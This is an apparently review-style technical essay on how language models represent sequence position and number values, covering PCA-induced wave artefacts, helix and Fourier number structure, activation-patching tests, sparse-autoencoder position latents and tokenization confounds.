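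A random walk moves ever further from its start, whereas GPT-2's position vectors stay at a roughly constant length after the first 100 positions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a pull towards the origin, which settle at a nearly fixed distance from it and move around on a sphere. The components of such a walk are still waves, but a stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly across them. When the pull is so strong that each point is independent of the one before, no wave stands out.

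In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) described the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that paper by Dyer and Kording (2023), explains that oscillating components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when a data set contains shifted versions of a signal. Neither condition requires the signal itself to oscillate.

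A blog post by Konstantin (2012) demonstrates the effect of shifts with a jagged signal made of 50 random levels, each held for five time steps. PCA of 1,000 copies of the signal, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapping around to the start, returns sine waves. The wrapping puts the 250 time steps on a ring, and the random shifts make the similarity between any two steps depend only on the distance between them, so the derivation for a ring applies.

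Dyer and Kording warn that many different data sets can have similar components, which makes it hard to attribute a component to a particular cause. Repeating the analysis on fresh data doesn't solve this, because the fresh data will be just as smooth and give the same waves. A method designed to look for rotations may not help either. They cite evidence that jPCA, one such method used on brain recordings, can find rotations where none exist.

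### Packing many values into few dimensions

The waves discussed so far come from the analysis. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for a model itself to learn a curved arrangement. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, keeps count of the characters in a line of text. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three principal components, and six components explain 95% of the variance.

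A curve that bends through a handful of dimensions is a compromise between storing 150 values along a straight line and giving each value its own perpendicular direction. It keeps neighbours similar, separates distant values and leaves all the vectors at about the same length. On a straight line, neighbouring values would have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the vectors at the far end would be very long. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard size before using them, which removes most of the difference between two vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Perpendicular directions would avoid this problem, but they would take 150 dimensions and make 41 no more similar to 42 than to 150.

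Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with two toy models. The first starts from an ideal arrangement without any shortage of dimensions: 150 unit vectors on a ring, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. They then keep only the five directions that preserve the most of this pattern. For a ring, these are a constant and the waves with one and two cycles. If each vector resembles only a few neighbours, the five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two items separated by an angle $\varphi$ around the ring becomes approximately

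$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi}{5}.$$

The similarity is 1 for an item with itself and falls to zero at 30 steps. It then drops to −0.25 at about 44 steps, returns to zero at 60 and reaches +0.2 at 75, on the opposite side of the ring. In the ideal arrangement, all these distant pairs had a similarity of zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall ringing, and it comes from leaving out the faster waves. In a three-dimensional plot of the one-cycle pair and one of the two-cycle waves, the ring ripples, going up and down twice on its way around.

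The second toy model, which has no projection step, simulates 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others, and the sequence again closes into a ring. The points settle into a rippled curve whose similarities show two rings. Shrinking the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam on a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same layout for colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. They also mention GPT-2's position helix as one of the first cases noticed.

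The ripples in the simulation can't come from PCA, because the points really do lie on a bent curve. But the researchers chose the attraction and repulsion, and nobody has shown that training a language model minimises the same quantity. The toy models make it plausible that any ordered variable with many values will end up on a rippled curve if the model has to distinguish neighbouring values. This would apply to number values as much as to positions, so showing that the curve is real, rather than exaggerated by PCA, wouldn't help identify the variable.

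### When sinusoidal position vectors are close to optimal

The toy models assume that neighbours should be similar. For position vectors, Cirrincione offers a reason in the text itself. Some words are more common at the start of a text than later on, so each position $i$ has its own distribution $\mu_i$ over tokens. The theory measures how different two positions are by the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(\mu_i, \mu_j) = \Big(\sum_v \big(\sqrt{\mu_i(v)} - \sqrt{\mu_j(v)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

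where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. An ideal encoding would place the position vectors at exactly these distances from each other. The shortfall is called stress:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert - d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j)^2}.$$

Cirrincione finds a good encoding with classical multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into dot products and then does the same calculation as PCA. If the token distributions change smoothly with position, the best vectors are therefore approximately waves, and the sinusoidal formula is close to optimal.

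Some evidence in the same paper limits this conclusion. On a synthetic corpus with 32 positions, a three-dimensional encoding had 99.8% less stress than the sinusoidal one. On two collections of film reviews, the sinusoidal encoding had much higher stress than ALiBi, a scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Scale may account for part of such a gap, because stress as defined also penalises vectors that have the right shape but the wrong overall size. The optimality proof is also weaker than it sounds, because classical scaling minimises the error in the dot products, not stress itself. Cirrincione adds that lower stress doesn't guarantee better task performance.

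The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the best possible solution for learned position vectors gives every position a different vector. It conjectures that positions with similar token distributions also get nearby vectors, but proves this only for an idealised kind of network whose output changes almost linearly with its parameters. If the conjecture holds more widely, learned position vectors would meet both requirements of the toy models, with neighbours close together and no two positions sharing a vector.

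### Are the curves artefacts?

These shapes can still be evidence about a model, even though smooth data of almost any kind give them. PCA chooses the angle from which to view the points but doesn't move them, so an ordering along an arch reflects real differences between the vectors. In the warbler data, for example, the first component did follow where the birds lived. But a single ordered variable produces the ordering, the U and the S, so the two curves shouldn't be treated as further discoveries with their own causes.

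The shape of such a curve doesn't show whether a model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Haiku by replacing the part of its vectors that lies in the six-dimensional space of the character count, which changed whether the model started a new line. The model therefore depends on that curve, even though its shape is as generic as any.

The bend can even be useful, because a rotation can move every count along the curve by the same amount, as in the sinusoidal formula. A model can then compare two quantities with a dot product that peaks when they differ by a chosen amount, which points on a straight line don't allow.

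Smoothness also doesn't explain some waves, because it favours the longest ones. In a random walk through 1,000 points, the wave that repeats every 10 points has less than 0.002% of the variance. Similarity between neighbouring values therefore can't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues found in the embeddings of numbers. Those peaks require numbers ten apart to resemble each other more than the smooth trend would predict, which suggests that the model has learned something about how people write numbers.

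## What structure do models learn for number values?

Many language models represent a number value as a set of angles on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a component that grows with the value. A position curve can resemble parts of this structure, but position can't explain the main evidence, because the numerals in the key studies were either all at the same sequence position or taken directly from the embedding table, which contains no position signal.

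Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from a company that studies how neural networks work internally, uses the number 17 as an example. Dividing 17 by 2, 5, 10 and 100 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 7 and 17, and each remainder is a place on the circle with that period. Adding 1 to a number turns each circle by 360 degrees divided by its period, which gives these angles:

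| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 61.2° |
| 18 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 64.8° |
| 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |

The numbers 17 and 27 have the same angle on three of the four circles. If every circle had radius 1, the distance between 17 and 27 would be 0.62, and the distance between 17 and 18 would be 2.40. On a smooth curve that doesn't loop back on itself, 17 would be closer to 18 than to 27.

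The largest circle, which has period 100, is enough to distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles add precision, but calls the reason for them an open question. For example, 17 is only 3.6 degrees from 16 and 18 on the largest circle, but directly opposite both on the circle of period 2.

### The generalised helix

In the most detailed study of this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and also examined Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360, which are all single tokens in its vocabulary, and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They used these activations instead of the raw embeddings because earlier work had found that the first layer does important processing of numbers. The Fourier spectrum of these activations over number value had sharp peaks at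 periods 2, 5 and 10.

The peak at period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, probably because the spectrum only includes waves that fit a whole number of times into the sample. A wave of period 2 fits 180 times into 360 numbers but 180.5 times into 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation and justify keeping period 2 with their later tests of what the model uses.

PCA over the whole range also showed a sharp jump in the first component at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Over 0 to 99 alone, the first component was nearly linear in the number. The distance between two numbers' vectors grew less than proportionally with the difference between the numbers, and it oscillated around that trend with a period of 10.

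To combine the line with the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark model the residual stream that enters layer $l$ at the numeral $a$ as

$$h_a^l = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big].$$

Each column of the matrix $C$ is a direction in the model's vector space, and $B(a)$ specifies how far to go in each direction. With one period this is an ordinary helix. With several it is the generalised helix, in which all the circles share one linear direction. The full version uses periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so $B(a)$ has nine entries. (In practice only eight matter, because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number.)

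For each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the vectors at the first numeral in addition problems $a+b$, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They reduced these vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA, then used linear regression to find $C$.

### Where the numerals stood

For the addition problems, every prompt to GPT-J and Pythia began with the instruction "Output ONLY a number." and then gave the problem, such as "15+27=". Llama's prompts began with a different sentence, which was also the same every time. Because each number from 0 to 99 is a single token, $a$ always has the same sequence position in a given model's prompts, and so does $b$. The tokens before $a$ are also identical, so the vectors for two values of $a$ can differ only because the numerals differ.

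The paper doesn't give the exact input for the run from 0 to 360, so its set-up is less certain. The most natural reading is that each integer went into the model separately, which would give them all the same position. Even if they were in one long list, position could have affected the vectors only through the first layer's attention, because GPT-J uses rotary encoding. The causal tests below also support the same periods, using prompts where the position is fixed.

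### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the structure, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with a method called activation patching. Suppose GPT-J solves 15+27 correctly. They store its vector at "15", then run the model on a problem with a different first number, such as 62+27. During the second run, they replace the vector at "62" with the stored one and measure how much the score for 42, the answer to the first problem, goes up:

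$$LD_a^l = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(a+b).$$

A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Researchers then repeat the test using the helix's approximation of the stored vector instead of the vector itself. If the approximation keeps all the information the model uses, the logit should rise as much as it did with the original vector.

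They compared the helix with the first nine PCA components and with a polynomial in $a$ that has no periodic terms. The results below are averages over 100 pairs of prompts for GPT-J, at the layer where each method did best:

| Task | Actual vector | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
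| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

On addition problems, the helix recovers 86% of the actual vector's effect and outperforms PCA, even though PCA picks the directions with the most variance. The circles alone, without the linear direction, still score 6.83. Most of the helix's effect on addition therefore comes from its periodic part, which is harder to reproduce from position than a linear trend.

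Removing the helix directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix still outperformed PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest.

They ran two further checks, which would be less useful in a study with a position confound. They first fitted the helix to numbers in a random order. This version had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. But in an ascending list, shuffling the values would also break their match with position, so the check would give the same result if position had produced the curve. They then fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3. The omitted numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example, but points along any smooth curve would do the same.

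The helix did worse than PCA on the last three tasks in the table. For division by 5, the polynomial did as well as the helix, so the periodic terms gave no advantage. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix to add, but that number representations may contain further structure that other tasks depend on.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$ by rotating the circular parts of their helix representations, much as one adds hours on a clock face. A few attention heads copy the representations of $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Middle layers combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert this into the answer. They could not isolate the exact step that combines the angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for $a+b$ fitted less well, and they suspect this model also uses other methods.

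GPT-J's errors are consistent with it representing numbers on circles. When it gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Numbers ten apart have the same angles on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only on the largest circle and the line. To test addition with a line alone, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to the number vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and added numbers by adding points on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

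### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, instead describe one circle for each decimal digit. They began with the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if the model had got one digit wrong. If the model stored only an imprecise total, small errors such as 831 instead of 833 should be the most common.

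To test this idea, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B every number from 1 to 2,000 as a separate input and recorded the vector at its last token. They then trained a probe for each digit. A digit $t$ in base $b$ has the target point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\big),$$

so in base 10 the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle. From the layer numbered 3 onwards, the probes recovered all the digits of unseen numbers 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%, though base 5 did relatively well. A single circle for all 2,000 values gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

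These digit circles have the same periods as parts of the helix, but they turn in jumps. The circle for the tens digit stays still from 40 to 49 and then turns by 36 degrees at 50, whereas the helix's circle of period 100 turns by 3.6 degrees at every number.

Position can't explain the probes' success. In Llama 3 8B, each number from 1 to 999 is a single token, so they all occupy the same position. Mistral uses a separate token for each digit, so "7" ends at the number's first token and "347" at its third. The last token's position therefore shows how many digits a number has, and so roughly how large it is. But all 900 three-digit numbers end at the same position, so position can't distinguish them.

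Levy and Geva also changed digits inside Llama by giving it problems such as "375+0=" and reversing the part of the vector that lies on one digit's circle. This half turn should add 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so applying it to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close to it in about half. Replacing the numeral with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. The intervention shows that the model uses the digit circles, but the modest success rate means it may also represent the same number in other ways.

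### Evidence from the embedding table

The cleanest way to rule out position is to read the token embeddings directly from the model's embedding table. The numerals have no sequence position there because the model isn't run on any text. This holds even for GPT-2, which adds its position vectors after looking up the token embeddings.

Embeddings could still reflect where numerals usually occur in the training texts. For example, 3 comes before 4 in counting, which may help make their embeddings similar. But this similarity would be a learned property of the numerals, not a signal from their positions in the current input.

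Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the token embeddings of many pre-trained models. In their experiments, a GPT-2 XL model pre-trained on general text reached 99.74% accuracy after further training on addition. The same network trained on addition from scratch did worse and used only low-frequency components, which indicate the approximate size of the answer. A new network that started with pre-trained token embeddings reached perfect accuracy on the test problems. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that the network did not learn when trained from scratch.

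Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to decode exact values from the embeddings of 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Each number has only one embedding, so an ordinary classifier could not recognise a number left out of its training. Their probe instead learns to match embeddings to entries in a fixed table of sines and cosines for all 1,000 numbers. An unseen number already has an entry, so the probe can identify it if its embedding follows the same pattern as the others.

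They divided the numbers into 20 groups of 50 and tested each group in turn. For nearly all models, this probe identified unseen numbers almost perfectly, and it consistently outperformed probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when they shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, so the result depends on how the embeddings are arranged by value.

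OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its number embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It may store number values in another form or compute them in later layers, so a flat spectrum in the embeddings is weak evidence that an ordered curve in a later layer is positional.

Kadlčík and colleagues also found some evidence that the pattern matters for arithmetic. In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded the wrong values from the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted these four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. They acknowledge that this is a small experiment.

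### Similar structure in different models

Models from different families seem to learn nearly the same arrangement of number embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For every pair, it measured whether numbers with similar embeddings in one model also had similar embeddings in the other. Agreement was consistently higher for numbers than for 1,000 random shared tokens, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the rest less closely.

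Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength. Of the roughly 500 waves that fit into a series of 1,000 numbers, the same 63 were strongest in all eight models. This agreement is partly due to selection, because the researchers picked 63 as the largest count at which every model agreed. The comparison with random tokens is more informative, because the models didn't agree on the top 63 waves for those. The study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't cover the known exception, OLMo 2 32B.

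The same study followed numbers through the layers of six models, using ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Probes based on sine waves recovered unseen numbers with more than 80% accuracy in nearly all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually also worked on others. Numerals in ordinary sentences occur at many different positions, so position doesn't predict their value well. The results would therefore be hard to explain if the number pattern depended on numerals appearing in order, although this wasn't a controlled test.

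Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts performed much worse on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both kinds of text. A result from one fixed prompt may therefore not generalise to other texts, even if position does not confound it.

### Periods that come from base ten

The clearest mark of number structure is a group of peaks at periods related to ten. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers can only contain waves of period 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, because a whole number of cycles has to fit into ten steps. Zhou and colleagues found all of these except 3⅓ in the outputs of GPT-2 XL's layers during addition. A position circle could have a period close to 10 by coincidence, as one of albert-base-v2's does (10.4 tokens), but producing the whole group would require more circles with matching periods.

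Base-ten periods appear even for quantities with a different natural cycle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They trained probes on ordinary addition for every period from 1 to 150 and could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they found base-ten circles for months, weekdays and hours, although months repeat every 12. August is the eighth month, and the model seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 before converting 14 to February.

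To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the vector for the month question into an unrelated addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14 but sometimes answered 114. These two numbers have the same angle on all six circles, so the circles alone don't distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues could also use the probes to steer the model towards a chosen month, but only by making the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's post calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

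Fu and colleagues found that even a full set of peaks doesn't guarantee usable number structure. A full set still suggests number values rather than a smooth position signal.

A break between 99 and 100 is another useful sign of number structure if each numeral is a single token, because a smooth position curve should not place those two numerals especially far apart. In a model that splits numbers into digits, position could also cause the break, since the last digit moves one position further along at 100. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, roughly the first 100 position vectors are irregular, so a gradual change near the hundredth numeral of a long ascending list could be positional. A sharp jump that stays between 99 and 100 when the list starts later in the text would be much better evidence of number structure.

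Low-frequency components, which change slowly with value, are ambiguous because almost any smooth ordering has them. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw many in GPT-J's spectrum and treated them with caution. They included period 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Over the range 0 to 99, a wave of period 100 completes exactly one cycle, so a smooth trend of any origin would contribute to it. Its sine is also strongly correlated with a straight line over this range (about −0.78), so a fit can't cleanly separate the two.

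Testing a longer range can help distinguish a smooth trend from learned number structure. If the strongest slow wave always completes one cycle over the whole range, a smooth trend is enough to explain it. If its period stays at 100 when the range grows to 200, the model is more likely to have learned something about hundreds. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on sums up to 200 and still recovered period 100, which supports learned structure in Llama.

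Short lists show much less of this structure. Over the six numerals in "0 1 2 3 4 5", a circle of period 10 makes only about half a turn, so the list is too short to show a pattern repeating after ten steps. Of the usual peaks, only period 2, the alternation between even and odd, fits a whole number of times into six numbers.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers from 1 to 9 in several kinds of sentences. Similarity between the numbers' vectors fell steadily as the numbers got further apart, but a position curve would produce the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the direction that separated odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular (88.8 degrees) to the direction for size. However, these vectors came from sentences about parity and prime numbers, such as "The set of odd numbers includes three",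 where the word "odd" comes before the number. The separation may therefore partly reflect the sentence instead of the numeral.

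## How does sequence position get into the vector of a numeral?

GPT-2 adds a position vector to a numeral's token embedding before the first layer. Rotary models don't add a position vector, but their attention layers can still write position into the numeral's vector. In both kinds of model, a numeral's position often correlates with its value, because larger numbers take more digits and people write numbered lists in ascending order.

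### Averaging over many occurrences

Researchers often record a numeral in many texts and average its vectors so that everything unrelated to the number cancels out. Whether position cancels depends on where the numeral occurred. Let $w_n(m)$ be the share of the occurrences of value $n$ that were at position $m$. At the entrance to GPT-2's first layer, the average vector for $n$ is

$$\bar{x}_n = e(n) + \sum_m w_n(m)\, p_m .$$

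The token embedding $e(n)$ is the same every time, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The other term is a weighted average of position vectors. Two values $a$ and $b$ therefore differ by

$$\bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_b = e(a) - e(b) + \sum_m \big(w_a(m) - w_b(m)\big)\, p_m .$$

If $a$ and $b$ occurred equally often at every position, the weights match and the sum is zero. Otherwise, the difference usually also contains some positional information. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because extra occurrences reduce the noise in the averages but don't change the weights.

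In the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5", $n$ occurs only at position $n+1$, so the averages contain the complete position curve. When the occurrences of each value are spread over more positions, the averages contain a blurred version of the curve. If the curve is a helix, averaging over occurrences spread evenly across one full turn cancels the circular part and leaves only the advance along the axis. A position signal in averaged data can therefore look like a straight line even if the model's position vectors form a helix.

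### Eight numerals with no order

A small example shows how far this can go. Give the eight numerals 0 to 7 token embeddings that are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every pair is then $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 7, and the embeddings have no order at all. In three further dimensions, add the position vectors

$$p_k = \big(3\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{8},\ 3\sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{8},\ k\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7,$$

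which make one turn of a helix. Now write the numerals in ascending order, so that numeral $k$ is at position $k$.

To find how much each part contributes, add up the squared distances from the mean. The circle contributes $8 \times 9 = 72$ and the advance along the axis contributes 42. The token embeddings contribute only 7. The three position dimensions therefore hold 114 of 121, or about 94% of the variance, and a plot of them shows the eight numerals in perfect order along a helix. PCA finds almost the same picture without knowing which dimensions to look at, and its first three components hold about 97%. (They do slightly better because they tilt a little into the token dimensions.)

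Suppose instead that each numeral occurs once at every position and the researcher averages its eight vectors. Each average is then $e(k)$ plus the same vector, $(0, 0, 3.5)$. All pairs are $\sqrt{2}$ apart again, and PCA gives seven components of equal size. The averages no longer contain the helix, but the 64 individual vectors still do, with all eight numerals at each of its points.

Real data usually fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens to the averages if each numeral occurs at its place in the list for some share of the time, and is otherwise spread evenly over all eight positions:

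| Share of occurrences at the numeral's place in the list | Variance of the averages in the position dimensions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 0% | 0% |

The position part shrinks in proportion to the share, and its variance shrinks with the square of the share. Even at a 10% share, the first principal component separates the first four numerals from the last four. The token embeddings vary equally in seven directions, so a little variance from position is enough to determine which direction becomes the first component.

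The percentages depend on the sizes chosen for the example. With a smaller helix or longer token embeddings, position would account for less of the variance. Real token embeddings for numerals also have their own order, which would compete with position in the plot.

### Why perpendicular vectors don't prevent the leak

GPT-2's token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular. Gibson found that the cosine similarity between them never exceeds 0.15. The highest value comes from a glitch token, a vocabulary item on which models behave oddly.

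GPT-2's position and token embeddings also occupy largely different directions. About 30 directions capture the position embeddings very well, and most of these are directions in which the token embeddings vary least. The leading position directions concentrate on roughly 40 of the vector's 768 entries, so adding the position vector is close to appending a few extra entries to the token vector. The position directions still overlap slightly with some of the strongest token directions.

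It's tempting to conclude that position can't interfere with number structure. But the token and position vectors in the eight-numeral example were exactly perpendicular, and the helix appeared anyway. The squared distance between numeral $a$ at position $i$ and numeral $b$ at position $j$ is

$$\lVert e(a) - e(b)\rVert^2 + \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 + 2\,\big(e(a)-e(b)\big)\cdot\big(p_i-p_j\big).$$

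If the two kinds of vector are perpendicular, the last term is zero, but the full distance between the positions remains. PCA uses these total distances, so it returns the directions that vary most, whether they belong to tokens or to positions. A linear probe can likewise use any direction that helps predict the value.

Perpendicular position and token vectors help a component that reads only some directions. The weights of GPT-2's first layer suggest that its queries and keys are sensitive to the main position directions, while its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately after attention, is mostly insensitive to them. Researchers could also restrict their analysis to the token directions, but a standard PCA plot doesn't do this.

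Layer normalisation makes the separation less clean. This step rescales a vector to a standard length before attention reads it. According to Gibson, once some constants have been absorbed into the weights, the input to attention for token $t$ at position $i$ is

$$\frac{e(t) + p_i}{\lVert e(t) + p_i\rVert} .$$

The token's contribution to the rescaled vector is $e(t)$ divided by the length of the sum, which also depends on the position. If the token and position vectors are perpendicular, that length is $\sqrt{\lVert e(t)\rVert^2 + \lVert p_i\rVert^2}$. For example, if the token embedding has length 3 and the position vector has length 4, the sum has length 5, and the token's part of the rescaled vector has length 0.6. With a position vector of length 6, the token's part drops to about 0.45. A probe that reads number value from the token directions alone would then give a lower reading at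 the second position, even though neither position vector has a component in those directions.

Gibson argues that a model can limit this problem by keeping its position vectors nearly constant in length, as GPT-2 does after about the first 100 positions. The earlier vectors vary more in length, so the effect should be strongest for numerals in short prompts. The length of the numeral's embedding also matters, because a longer embedding leaves a smaller share of the rescaled vector for position.

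The first layer then copies position into additional directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explains that the output of a first-layer attention head in GPT-2 varies across occurrences of the same token because of the position embedding, which the head's weights transform. Removing only the original position directions after this layer could therefore miss part of the position signal.

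### Position features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a different view of the same mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger model. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it computes

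$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The list $f(x)$ has many more entries, called latents, than $x$. Training pushes most of them to zero while keeping the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Researchers work out what a latent responds to by finding the inputs that activate it.

This method is unusually simple to use at the input to GPT-2's first layer, because every possible vector there is one token embedding plus one position embedding. Researchers can feed the autoencoder every combination instead of sampling text. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small, trained on texts of 128 tokens, has 24,576 latents, of which only about 50 respond mainly to position. Most of those are active over a range of neighbouring positions. There are fewer of them than positions, probably because neighbouring position vectors are so similar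 that separate latents would add little. For a given token, some latents stay active at about the same strength in every position.

The separation fails beyond position 128. The position latents then respond as they would to much earlier positions, and some token latents respond to the wrong tokens. For example, a latent that normally indicates arrows such as "->" activates on the word fragment "leep". A latent for a numeral could misfire in the same way, so a numeral study that uses an autoencoder has to stay within the text length it was trained on.

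*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two position latents in GPT-2 small that could be mistaken for number latents. The same two latents were the most frequently active in every autoencoder compared. One is active on about 40% of tokens and is stronger for later tokens. The other is active on about 35% and is stronger for earlier tokens, excluding the first. On the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5", one would rise and the other fall as the values increased, so a researcher who looked only at such prompts could label them "large number" and "small number".

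Experiments on position can expose this mistake. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* plots the average activation of latents in GPT-2 small against position. In most layers the average rises and falls about twice over 1,024 tokens, which fits the helix of the position embeddings. In layers 1 to 3 it does so four times, and the post's explanation for this is speculative. Setting the position embeddings to zero or shuffling them removed the regular pattern. Both changes also made the model worse at predicting text, but they are still good evidence that the position embeddings cause the oscillation.

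### Long numerals end later

Number value can determine position even without a list. If a tokenizer gives every digit its own token, a numeral with $d$ digits that starts at position $s$ ends at position $s + d - 1$. Researchers often record the vector at the last token, because in GPT-style models that is the first one that can draw on all the digits:

| Numeral | Digits | Position of the last digit |
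|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | $s$ |
| 34 | 2 | $s + 1$ |
| 347 | 3 | $s + 2$ |
| 3470 | 4 | $s + 3$ |

A numeral gains a digit each time its value grows tenfold, so the position of its last digit roughly tracks the logarithm of the value. Over a range such as 1 to 10,000, a smooth position signal would make the numerals appear to lie on a number line that compresses large values. Some researchers expect models to have such a number line because people seem to have one.

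The shift also affects every later token. If every digit is a token, the numeral 27 starts at the third token in "5+27=" and at the fifth in "125+27=". The position of the equals sign depends on the lengths of both numbers.

Models with larger number tokens have fewer of these shifts, but the shifts can come at unexpected places. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) studied a smaller version of GPT-2 with the same tokenizer. With a space in front, every integer from 0 to 361 is one token, but 362 splits into " 36" and "2". The last token therefore moves by one position between 361 and 362, although 362 is not special as a quantity. A jump in a plot exactly there would suggest tokenization as the cause, but not necessarily through position, because the last token also changes from the whole numeral to only its final digit.

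The same ambiguity affects the jumps that researchers have found at 10 and 100. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) placed numerals from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130 in sentences such as "Approximately {N} cases were observed", averaged each numeral's vectors over four sentences, and tried to predict the distances between the averages from the logarithms of the values. Adding a fixed amount to the predicted distance for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100 improved the fit in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis.

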